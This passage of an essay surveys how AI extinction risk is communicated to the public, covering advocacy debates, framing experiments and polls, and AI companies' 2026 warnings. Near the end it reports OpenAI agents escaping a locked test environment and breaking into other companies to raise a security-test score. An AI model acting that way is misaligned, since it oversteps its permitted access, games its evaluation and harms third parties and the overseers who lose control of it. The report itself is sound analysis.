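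One critic also doubted that a stronger SB 1047 would have won over anyone who opposed the actual bill, especially the companies and investors who lobbied against it. Soares recalled thinking that his stronger version would be less likely to pass but better for the public debate. The same critic believed that politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that blunt speakers deserved some of the credit. Both causes were at work over the same years, so evidence from private meetings can't show how much each contributed.

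### Whether moderation is a lie

Soares criticised moderate advocates as ineffective. Two years earlier, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the London AI company Conjecture, had accused them of dishonesty. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) described people who privately think AI development should stop but consider a stop politically impossible, and so publicly support something weaker. They argued that hiding a belief is a lie if it predictably leads others to believe something false, even if every sentence is true.

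This standard is stricter than Yudkowsky's rule of invariance under the whole story, which allowed writers to leave out details, and it is too strict if applied literally. One reader took iron supplements once a week and did not mention them in conversation. People presumably assumed that he took none, but nobody would call him a liar. The argument is more convincing if limited to serious matters where the listener relies on the speaker for advice.

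Leahy and Alfour were most concerned about the effect on other advocates. Suppose a legislator consults ten advisers on AI. Eight would like a worldwide halt, but only two say so, and the rest recommend safety tests. The legislator concludes that a halt is a fringe idea, which makes the two candid advisers look foolish and gives the others another reason to keep quiet. Leahy and Alfour said this was happening to them. AI companies had begun to adopt "responsible scaling policies", promises to test their models and to hold back if the dangers exceeded what the safeguards could handle. Safety researchers praised these policies in public, and people then told Leahy and Alfour that most of the field did not want to stop.

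The argument's weak point is its assumption that the moderates secretly agree. Paul Christiano, a researcher whom the essay names, replied that he had never hidden his views. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, gave rough estimates that show how someone could sincerely prefer regulation. He put the chance of disaster at 35%, falling to 25% with an American order in 2024 to stop training larger models, 5% with a good regulatory agency, and 3% with a strong international pause of ten years or more. Someone who accepts these figures gains little by demanding the pause instead of the agency, and the agency would be far easier to get.

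Eli Tyre, who had recently interviewed people in AI policy, agreed with most of what Leahy and Alfour wrote but did not consider these omissions lies. He described why established advocates fear blunt newcomers. In his account, young enthusiasts meet congressional staff, propose a licensing scheme for AI, and reveal that they do not understand Congress. The staff are polite but laugh about it afterwards. Six months later, a respected think tank proposes something similar and finds that people already associate the idea with amateurs. Tyre believed this happens, but also that it pushes everyone towards the same cautious message, so the range of acceptable opinion never widens.

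The best argument for moderation is that advocates need not all sound alike. A group that demands a worldwide halt can make one that asks for safety tests look reasonable, and the second group can get meetings that the first cannot. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, did not think governments should enact a general pause, but he welcomed campaigns for one because they built public support for regulation. Tyre met someone at a policy organisation who wanted a new group to avoid coordinating its message with theirs, especially if the two groups disagreed. Duleba's first reason for candour, that others are already doing the diplomatic work, also relies on a division of labour.

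A blunt group can also harm its allies, as the story of the amateurs shows, and nobody in these discussions measured which effect is larger. A division of labour is easiest to defend when the groups really disagree. If everyone wants a halt but most of them pretend to be moderate, the legislator with ten advisers is still misinformed. Greenblatt and Soares do disagree, so both can tell an official exactly what they think and the official will still hear two different messages.

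### The book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Soares had proposed the book after his meetings in Washington convinced him that people were ready for the argument. He asked supporters to preorder copies because a place on the bestseller lists would attract journalists. The book reached the *New York Times* list.

*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, explains why Soares and his co-author did not begin with a more familiar problem, such as unemployment or faked videos. Their first reason was that people notice when you argue for something you consider secondary, and then trust you less. They had also found frank conversations about superintelligence more successful than attempts to redirect attention. They argued that solving the other problems would not solve this one, since a law against faked videos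 would not stop a company from building a superintelligence. They also thought there might be too little time to lead people gradually from small worries to large ones. They added that they had no expertise in politics.

Reviewers disagreed about the book. The *Guardian*'s critic found the argument clear and its conclusion hard to accept, while *New Scientist*'s critic thought it superficially appealing but fatally flawed. John Shanahan, a retired general who had led the American military's AI centre, endorsed the book before publication even though he doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction. He thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

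Before the book came out, Soares hoped that politicians and journalists would be taking the danger of extinction seriously by the end of the year. The bills to ban superintelligence came a year after the book, but they also followed the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, so it is hard to say how much the book contributed to the bills.

### A survey at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk about the book at Harvard University, then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, who raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what the audience thought at the beginning and the end.

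The researchers asked attendees how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies continued largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven probability ranges and said how confident they were. They also said whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match answers across both surveys for 89 of them.

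Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range for their estimate both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average, using the midpoint of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Average confidence rose slightly, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority went from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

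People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their minds most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
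| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This suits a campaign that wants to reach newcomers, and suggests that a blunt talk doesn't necessarily drive them away. The drop among experts was two people, so it may mean nothing. Kestin and Soares suggested that experts might have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that a model trained on human writing may understand human values.

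The audience was far from typical. People had chosen to attend an evening about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and half of them already thought a catastrophe was about as likely as not. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed with the sentence on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because the talk did not impress them.

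The study also had no control group. So many people are unlikely to have raised their estimates within about an hour for some unrelated reason, but they may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Researchers could have checked this by surveying a similar audience that heard a sceptic, and by asking everyone again a month later. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in the result. Above all, nobody heard a milder version of the talk, so the survey can't show whether bluntness worked better than moderation.

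### A picture of success

The AI Futures Project was explicit in a different way in July 2026, when it published *Plan A*, a scenario in which people handle the technology well. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had described how AI might escape control. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had written parts of both, explained the purpose in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He thought that "people can't even visualize what AI going well could look like", and that politicians could not regulate AI sensibly without knowing what they were aiming for. He suggested that voters use the plan as a minimum standard and ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to a future at least as good.

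In the scenario, the United States and China agree to control AI together. They trace an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips, move them to data centres that both can inspect, and then raise the permitted level of AI at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems as capable as the greatest human geniuses, and use these under heavy guard to cure diseases and work out how to make a superintelligence safe. Every American receives a share of the new wealth, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033. The scenario assumes that America makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests.

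MIRI's book describes what readers will lose if nobody stops the companies, while *Plan A* describes what they could gain by slowing down. The two are compatible, and Alexander sends readers to the book for an account of the danger. But he also hoped to win over people who want faster progress by promising them more growth and earlier cures than they had expected. He called it a coincidence that the safest plan would also please them. Readers have some reason to be suspicious of a forecast that suits its promoters so well, though he said the rest of the team had not been trying to produce one.

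The authors were less blunt than MIRI about the strangest parts. They moved the question of how to divide up the galaxies into an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find it too weird. They also disagree with MIRI about how long a halt should last. MIRI says it might need to last decades, whereas Alexander warned that an agreement between rivals would probably collapse if it went on too long, so the countries should get what they need from it within a decade or two.

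## What experiments show about content and framing

MIRI decided to talk about extinction before testing that message on the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such messages fail to mobilise people, and advised campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. They accept that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, so their dispute with MIRI is about how to persuade people, and experiments can settle part of it.

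### The case for concrete harms

The paper gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. People avoid or dismiss reminders of death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They engage most readily with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The research behind these claims comes from other fields, including advertising and cancer care. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that people respond to AI warnings in the same ways.

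The paper counts *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilised the public. This is a difficult case for this argument because nuclear war also threatens nearly everyone with death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and that millions had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, a warning of mass death can succeed when people have something real to compare it with.

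The paper also compares Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but they remained rare. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, after news reports linked a chatbot to the death of a 16-year-old Californian, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. But people often search for a story because it is already widely covered, and Trippenbach and colleagues describe this evidence as illustrative.

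Their own experiment compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States online. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

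Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, followed by inequality, mental health and, last, existential risk. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages per theme is a small sample, and one unpopular line about a chatbot therapist lowered the overall score for mental health.

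A ranking of messages shows which one people prefer, but not whether any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 6 in 100 people to contact their representative, and a message about extinction would lead 5 in 100. The jobs message would rank first, but the extinction message would be nearly as useful. If the figures were 6 and 5 in 10,000, the ranking could look the same, but both messages would be almost useless. The researchers had no control group that read nothing, so they could not tell these cases apart.

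The paper's other original data come from a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In that survey, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The paper also reports that around 60% of people in various polls, including this one, worry about losing control of AI. So people seem to worry about these dangers almost equally when asked about each separately, and jobs rank higher only when people have to choose. The two findings are compatible because someone can fear both dangers but write to a politician about only one.

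The researchers' focus groups complicate the case for talking about jobs. Participants cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the threat to it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The survey also identified groups that seemed more ready to act. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily, protest more than average and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" are older and richer, vote and sign petitions, and worry more about society than about themselves. A campaign about jobs would suit the first group better than the second.

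Trippenbach and colleagues hope that action on familiar harms will also reduce the risk of extinction. In their example, public anger about chatbots and suicide leads legislators to require safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for companies. The same rules could apply to systems that might escape human control. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that legislators might stop at parental controls, which would do nothing about superintelligence.

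Its disagreement with MIRI matters most here. Soares thinks listeners notice when advocates argue for something the advocates themselves consider secondary, and then trust them less. Neither side has tested its prediction. Researchers could test both predictions by giving one group a message about children and another a message about extinction, then asking each group whether it supports a treaty on superintelligence and how much it trusts the speaker.

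Opponents have noticed that campaigners test their themes. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a large British study in which messages about extinction largely failed, while those about warfare, the environment, job loss and harm to children did better. From these results, the article predicts a flood of alarming messages on the more successful themes. Its summary is second-hand and hostile, and the study may overlap with the research by Trippenbach and colleagues, so the article adds little independent support for their ranking. But it shows how an opponent can use such research to make a sincere concern about children look like a tactic.

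Campaigners may be able to combine several themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. One sequence of messages appealed to both men and women in both political groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and ended with future catastrophes. However, focus groups are small, and the result does not show that the messages appealed because of their order.

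### Extinction stories and present harms

Critics of the 2023 letters feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms that AI was already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

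Participants read five headlines with opening lines, all on one of three subjects: AI's existential risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. A control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

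The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about a quarter of readers each moving up one point. The result is evidence against the idea that people simply dismiss such warnings, but it doesn't show whether they would act on them.

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms too. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as critics had predicted, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In the third and largest experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from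 zero. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

These are good reasons to doubt that extinction stories distract individual readers. But a parliamentary committee has limited meeting time, so it is harder for a committee to discuss two problems than for a reader to worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's findings do not settle how such stories affect political agendas, funding and the attention of regulators.

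### Whether a nearer date matters

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a close date for transformative AI is enough to alarm people. Their study of 2,440 American adults is summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses. The predicted date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group received no date.

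In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), forecasts with nearer dates did not generally make people more worried about losing jobs. Nor did they increase support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). When the researchers combined the three groups, reading any of the forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not change which policies people supported. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss on its own. The researchers suggested that people may have found that date more believable than the others.

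That explanation is plausible but untested, and readers may also have already had early dates in mind. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the median American estimate was two years for the first AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Most experts would treat AGI and human-level AI as much the same thing, so the gap suggests that people were guessing what the terms meant.

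In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024. Only 28% thought AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as people, and most of those expected it to take more than 20 years. But 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Some respondents therefore expected AI to surpass people without ever matching them at every job, which is possible but probably not what they had in mind. Predicted dates for transformative AI mean little to people who have only a vague idea of what it is.

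Menon and Zhang's experiment was about unemployment, so it can't show how people would react to an early date for extinction. It also took place before the AI break-ins of 2026, and a forecast of "next year" might sound more believable now.

### Articles, videos and tone

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public aware of existential risks, has tested real news stories. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Otto, 2023) summarises the organisation's first study, from December 2022, which divided 500 Americans and Dutch people into ten groups of 50. Each group read one article or watched one video, and answered questions before and after. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

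The study had no control group. People who answer the same question twice, with an alarming video in between, can easily guess which way their answer is expected to change. The researchers asked participants to list likely causes of extinction, and reported that "awareness" had increased in 40% of participants. But they counted anyone who moved AI down the list as showing no effect, so the measure could not show a decrease.

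The study also offers a little evidence on Karnofsky's fear that warnings make people want to race. Participants became more worried about AI, but the share who wanted the military involved in its development did not rise. None of the experiments described here tested a message about beating China, so this evidence is far from settling the question.

The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study in April 2023 with 350 American adults, again 50 for each item. The table gives the approximate average change after reading or watching.

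| Item | Estimated chance of extinction from AI | Concern, on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *TIME*, Yudkowsky's call to shut AI down | +11 points | +1.3 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | +9 points | +1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on a pause | +9 points | +1.5 |
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI from going rogue | +8 points | +1.5 |
| Fox News, video about the White House's response | +8 points | +0.7 |
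| *TIME*, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | +4 points | +1.3 |
| Fox News, article about Geoffrey Hinton | +4 points | +0.9 |

Participants trusted Fox News least and its items raised concern least, so the observatory concluded that trusted outlets persuade people more. This may be true, but the two *TIME* articles had very different effects on the estimated chance of extinction, and the Fox video raised that estimate as much as *The Economist* did. With 50 people per item, a few extreme answers could change the order. Yudkowsky's article was the bluntest of the seven and produced the largest rise, so it evidently did not put off most of the study's readers.

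Both studies recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The forecaster Peter Wildeford cautioned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi also used Prolific but balanced their samples by ideology.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes an experiment on 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Besides a control group, one group read an article that described only the dangers of AI, another read a version that emphasised promising safety work, and a third read a version that moved from fear to hope. The fearful article raised perceived risk most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

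The fearful article also won the most support for a six-month pause. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were too small to be reliable. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and were more likely to think regulation would work. This fits the common-sense view that people want a solution as well as a warning. But each tone was represented by only one article, so other differences between the articles might explain the results. Johanna also urged caution because she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

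Critics often object when writers say that an AI "thinks" or "decides", because this may exaggerate what it can do. In an experiment between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues gave Americans articles about AI with or without such language (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). The language made no substantial difference to opinions about whether people might lose control of AI, whether safety tests work, or whether AI is good for society.

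The researchers also gave 97 people excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, to check that a single reading could change opinions at all. The excerpts changed opinions substantially. Across all 815 participants, an explicit argument about danger mattered more than human-like wording in an otherwise neutral text. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers chose the excerpts to be alarming and did not vary which danger they described.

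### The 52% figure

A pilot study by Noah Wilson provides weak evidence that a short article can increase concern about catastrophic risks from AI and support for federal regulation. After reading a three-minute article, 52% of readers said it had made them moderately or much more concerned about these risks, and 56% reported increased support for regulation. The article compared humanity's position with that of a young person who has to run a business with the help of others who understand it better.

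Wilson divided 100 people among four texts, so 25 people read this one and the 52% amounts to 13 of them. With a sample this small, the true figure could easily be 20 points higher or lower. Five of each text's readers were Wilson's friends and relatives, who had agreed to help and may have known what answer he hoped for. Wilson asked all the readers afterwards how much their concern had changed, which people judge poorly, and did not measure it before they read the article. Nobody read an unrelated article for comparison.

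Wilson also misinterprets an effect size of 0.228 as a moderate effect of reading on concern. The statistic measures how much the results for the four texts differed from one another, and those differences could easily have been due to chance. The pilot shows that some people will say a short article worried them. Wilson presented it as preparation for a larger study, which is a reasonable use.

### Advice to speakers

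Two campaign groups have published guides to discussing AI risk with friends or the public. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends saying "human extinction" instead of "existential risk", and "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment". It suggests mentioning real incidents, such as frauds that used faked videos, before discussing more powerful systems. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* compares AI with bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Engineers have to design a reactor's safety features before anyone switches it on.

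Most of this is sensible, but little of it has direct support from experiments.

| Advice | Given by | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Begin with something the listener already cares about | Both | People ranked jobs and children above extinction in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which did not compare ways of opening a conversation |
| Avoid jargon | Both | None; Hou and colleagues varied human-like wording, which is a different matter |
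| Use everyday comparisons | Both | Wilson's business analogy did not differ reliably from three other texts |
| Quote well-known experts | ControlAI | Wilson's text about experts' views did not differ reliably from the others either |
| Offer hope and practical remedies | Both | The hopeful article in Johanna's study increased support for regulation, but so did the fearful one |
| Listen before speaking | Both | None |

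The guides also recommend honesty about uncertainty, which is worth practising whether or not it persuades anyone. ControlAI advises speakers to acknowledge a sceptic's point and then "build a bridge" to their core message. Done clumsily, this is the same evasion that annoys people in interviews with politicians, and it is in some tension with the guide's advice to listen. The Center for AI Safety warns that people shut down when a speaker treats them as potential converts.

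Neither guide says much about the danger that listeners will conclude their own country should build powerful AI first. ControlAI's suggested line about curing diseases and solving climate change could even encourage that conclusion if the speaker never explains why a careless developer would lose control of the AI. A speaker who has read Karnofsky would want to explain this early.

### Agreement and priority

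Polls about AI can make the public look alarmed or indifferent, depending on the question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, asked people in several countries how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Someone can strongly agree with that after little thought and never think about it again. The 70% of American voters who agreed in an earlier poll that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority may likewise have soon stopped thinking about it.

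A harder test is whether people think of AI without being prompted. The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts how many include AI. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, published after the AI break-ins of summer 2026, reports that it had reached 34%.

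The latest figure comes from about 300 Prolific participants, so it could be off by about five points from chance alone, and by more if Prolific's users follow technology news more closely than other people. The observatory does not consider 34% very meaningful on its own. The rise is more convincing because the question stayed the same. This increase also suggests that events and news coverage have done more to spread the idea than any article in these experiments could have, though the observatory offers this explanation only as a guess.

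Even people who list AI as a possible cause of extinction may not treat it as a priority. In the 2025 survey used by Trippenbach and colleagues, when people named important problems without prompting, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in which 67% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, but 72% worried about it little or not at all. Both surveys took place before the summer of 2026, and priorities may have changed since.

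Economic worries are widespread too. In a poll reported by TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, 64% doubted that AI would benefit everybody. Among families with incomes of $50,000 or less, 55% were at least somewhat worried that AI would replace their jobs. These figures help explain why messages about jobs do well, but they too measure what people say when asked.

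### What these methods miss

Most participants in these experiments gave their opinions within minutes of reading, and nobody asked them again a month later. Otto cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect persists. If that held for the observatory's first study, the rise of 6.8 points in the estimated chance of extinction would shrink to about 3.4 points. But people who see the same message every week may change their minds more than people who read it once. The Harvard survey after Soares's talk has the same limitation.

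Participants also had to pay attention. Hou and colleagues paid them $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average, tested them on what they had read and discarded the answers of anyone who got fewer than 7 of 9 questions right. Outside an experiment, most people scroll past such material. Suppose an article about extinction raises concern by 10 points among its readers but only 1 in 100 people opens it, while an article about jobs raises concern by 3 points and 10 in 100 open it. The jobs article would raise average public concern three times as much, but the extinction article would look more effective in an experiment where everyone has to read what they are given.

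Hoes and Gilardi gave some people headlines about extinction and others headlines about benefits, but nobody read both. Outside the experiment, people hear competing messages. A voter in 2026 hears campaigners say that AI could kill everyone and the president say that he will not "stifle" it. A message that does well alone may become less persuasive after a good reply than one that seemed weaker at first. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns about everyday harms could, under some political conditions, provoke entrenched interests to dismiss AI risk as moral panic, so their preferred themes need to be tested against opposing replies as much as extinction does. Average effects can also hide differences between groups. In Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, the same paragraphs pushed groups with different values in opposite directions.

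Researchers have the most difficulty measuring whether a changed opinion leads to action. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, people became more concerned about unemployment but did not change which policies they supported. Even supporting a policy in a survey takes far less effort than campaigning for it. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants a petition for responsible AI development, but their main text does not report how many signed.

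Studies can be designed to measure real behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies in which AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to support one of eight causes. Participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address, or donate money. The conversations had sizeable effects on what people did. The paper also notes that, in other fields, effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always match. A similar study could give people a message about jobs, children or extinction, show half of them a rebuttal, and count how many sign a petition.

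## AI companies and their staff as the ones who warn

Those studies mostly varied the message, but listeners also judge the speaker. By 2026, some of the most prominent warnings about transformative AI came from the companies building it. Unlike most other speakers, these companies could act on their own warnings by slowing down, so listeners could compare their words with their actions.

### Two ideas of how the public learns

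In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it wanted to release a series of increasingly powerful systems, because a gradual transition would let people experience the benefits and drawbacks while governments wrote rules. It distrusted planning in the abstract, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. OpenAI also promised to act as if the risks were existential, and to change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted.

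The argument assumes that people learn about AI by using it, and that a weak system prepares them for a strong one. This is true of some harms. A teacher whose pupils hand in essays written by ChatGPT has learned something useful about the next chatbot. But people who have only used a program that answers questions have no experience of losing control of one that acts by itself. Governments also have to keep up with the releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to greet another tree.

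In 2019, when OpenAI was more cautious about releases, it temporarily withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company later called this "outsized caution" and blamed its old belief that AGI would arrive as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed, saying that the company had already taken the gradual approach by releasing GPT-2 in stages, and that many safety experts had appreciated its care given the information it had.

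Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gave four reasons why he and Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI. He expected market forces to produce many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices could greatly change the risks. He thought a company that praised its own technology could sound like a propagandist. He disliked AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Finally, he thought talk of uploaded minds and space exploration made people take the subject less seriously, which is close to Yudkowsky's advice about future shock. He then described the benefits at length, because he thought people needed hope as well as fear to motivate them.

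Amodei assumed that people learn from explanations and consider the speaker's interests and tone as well as the argument. He mainly worried that they would distrust a company's promises. Within two years, critics were also treating Anthropic's warnings as advertising.

### The warnings of summer 2026

Amodei began the year with a 38-page essay that warned of civilisation-level damage from superhuman AI, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain: Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). On 4 June his company, Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use evidence from inside the company to argue that Claude is doing a growing share of the work of building the next Claude. If this continues, AI could eventually design and train its own successors without human help, which the company calls full recursive self-improvement.

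Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude made the program about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It also admitted that an eightfold rise in the code each engineer completed per day almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

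Only an insider could have supplied these figures, and Anthropic gave readers reasons to discount them. But most of the piece describes how capable the models have become, and little of it explains how people might lose control of them. Karnofsky, whom Anthropic thanks for feedback on the piece, warned in 2023 that listeners grasp the power of AI more easily than the danger.

Anthropic asked for the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. It said a meaningful pause would need well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to be able to check that the others had stopped. Checking would be harder than counting missile silos, because a company can train an AI in secret. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. It acknowledged it could pause alone immediately, but thought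 this would mostly change which company was in the lead.

The press sometimes left out these conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging "an industrywide pause", whereas Scientific American reported, more accurately, that Anthropic wanted companies to be ready to slow down.

The companies' warnings gained a vivid example on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Anthropic later disclosed similar but less severe incidents.

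The public learned about this danger from the companies involved, not through gradual release, as OpenAI had expected in 2023. The agents used an unreleased model, so no customer could have encountered their behaviour. As companies rely more on unreleased models for research, the public will learn less from gradual release about the most advanced systems unless companies also disclose what happens inside their organisations.

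A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. An early version had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August.

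John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said the statement would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Hendrycks had hoped the extinction statement would have a similar effect. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

Most of these employees did not have to defy their employers to sign, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. OpenAI's endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, said only that development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, argued that superintelligence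 should not be restricted to a few institutions and was surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom". The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed the objection that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns*, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He now wanted companies to slow, but not halt, the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up.

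He gave two reasons for changing his position. AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. He had also seen from the July break-in what a group of misdirected agents could do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

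1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

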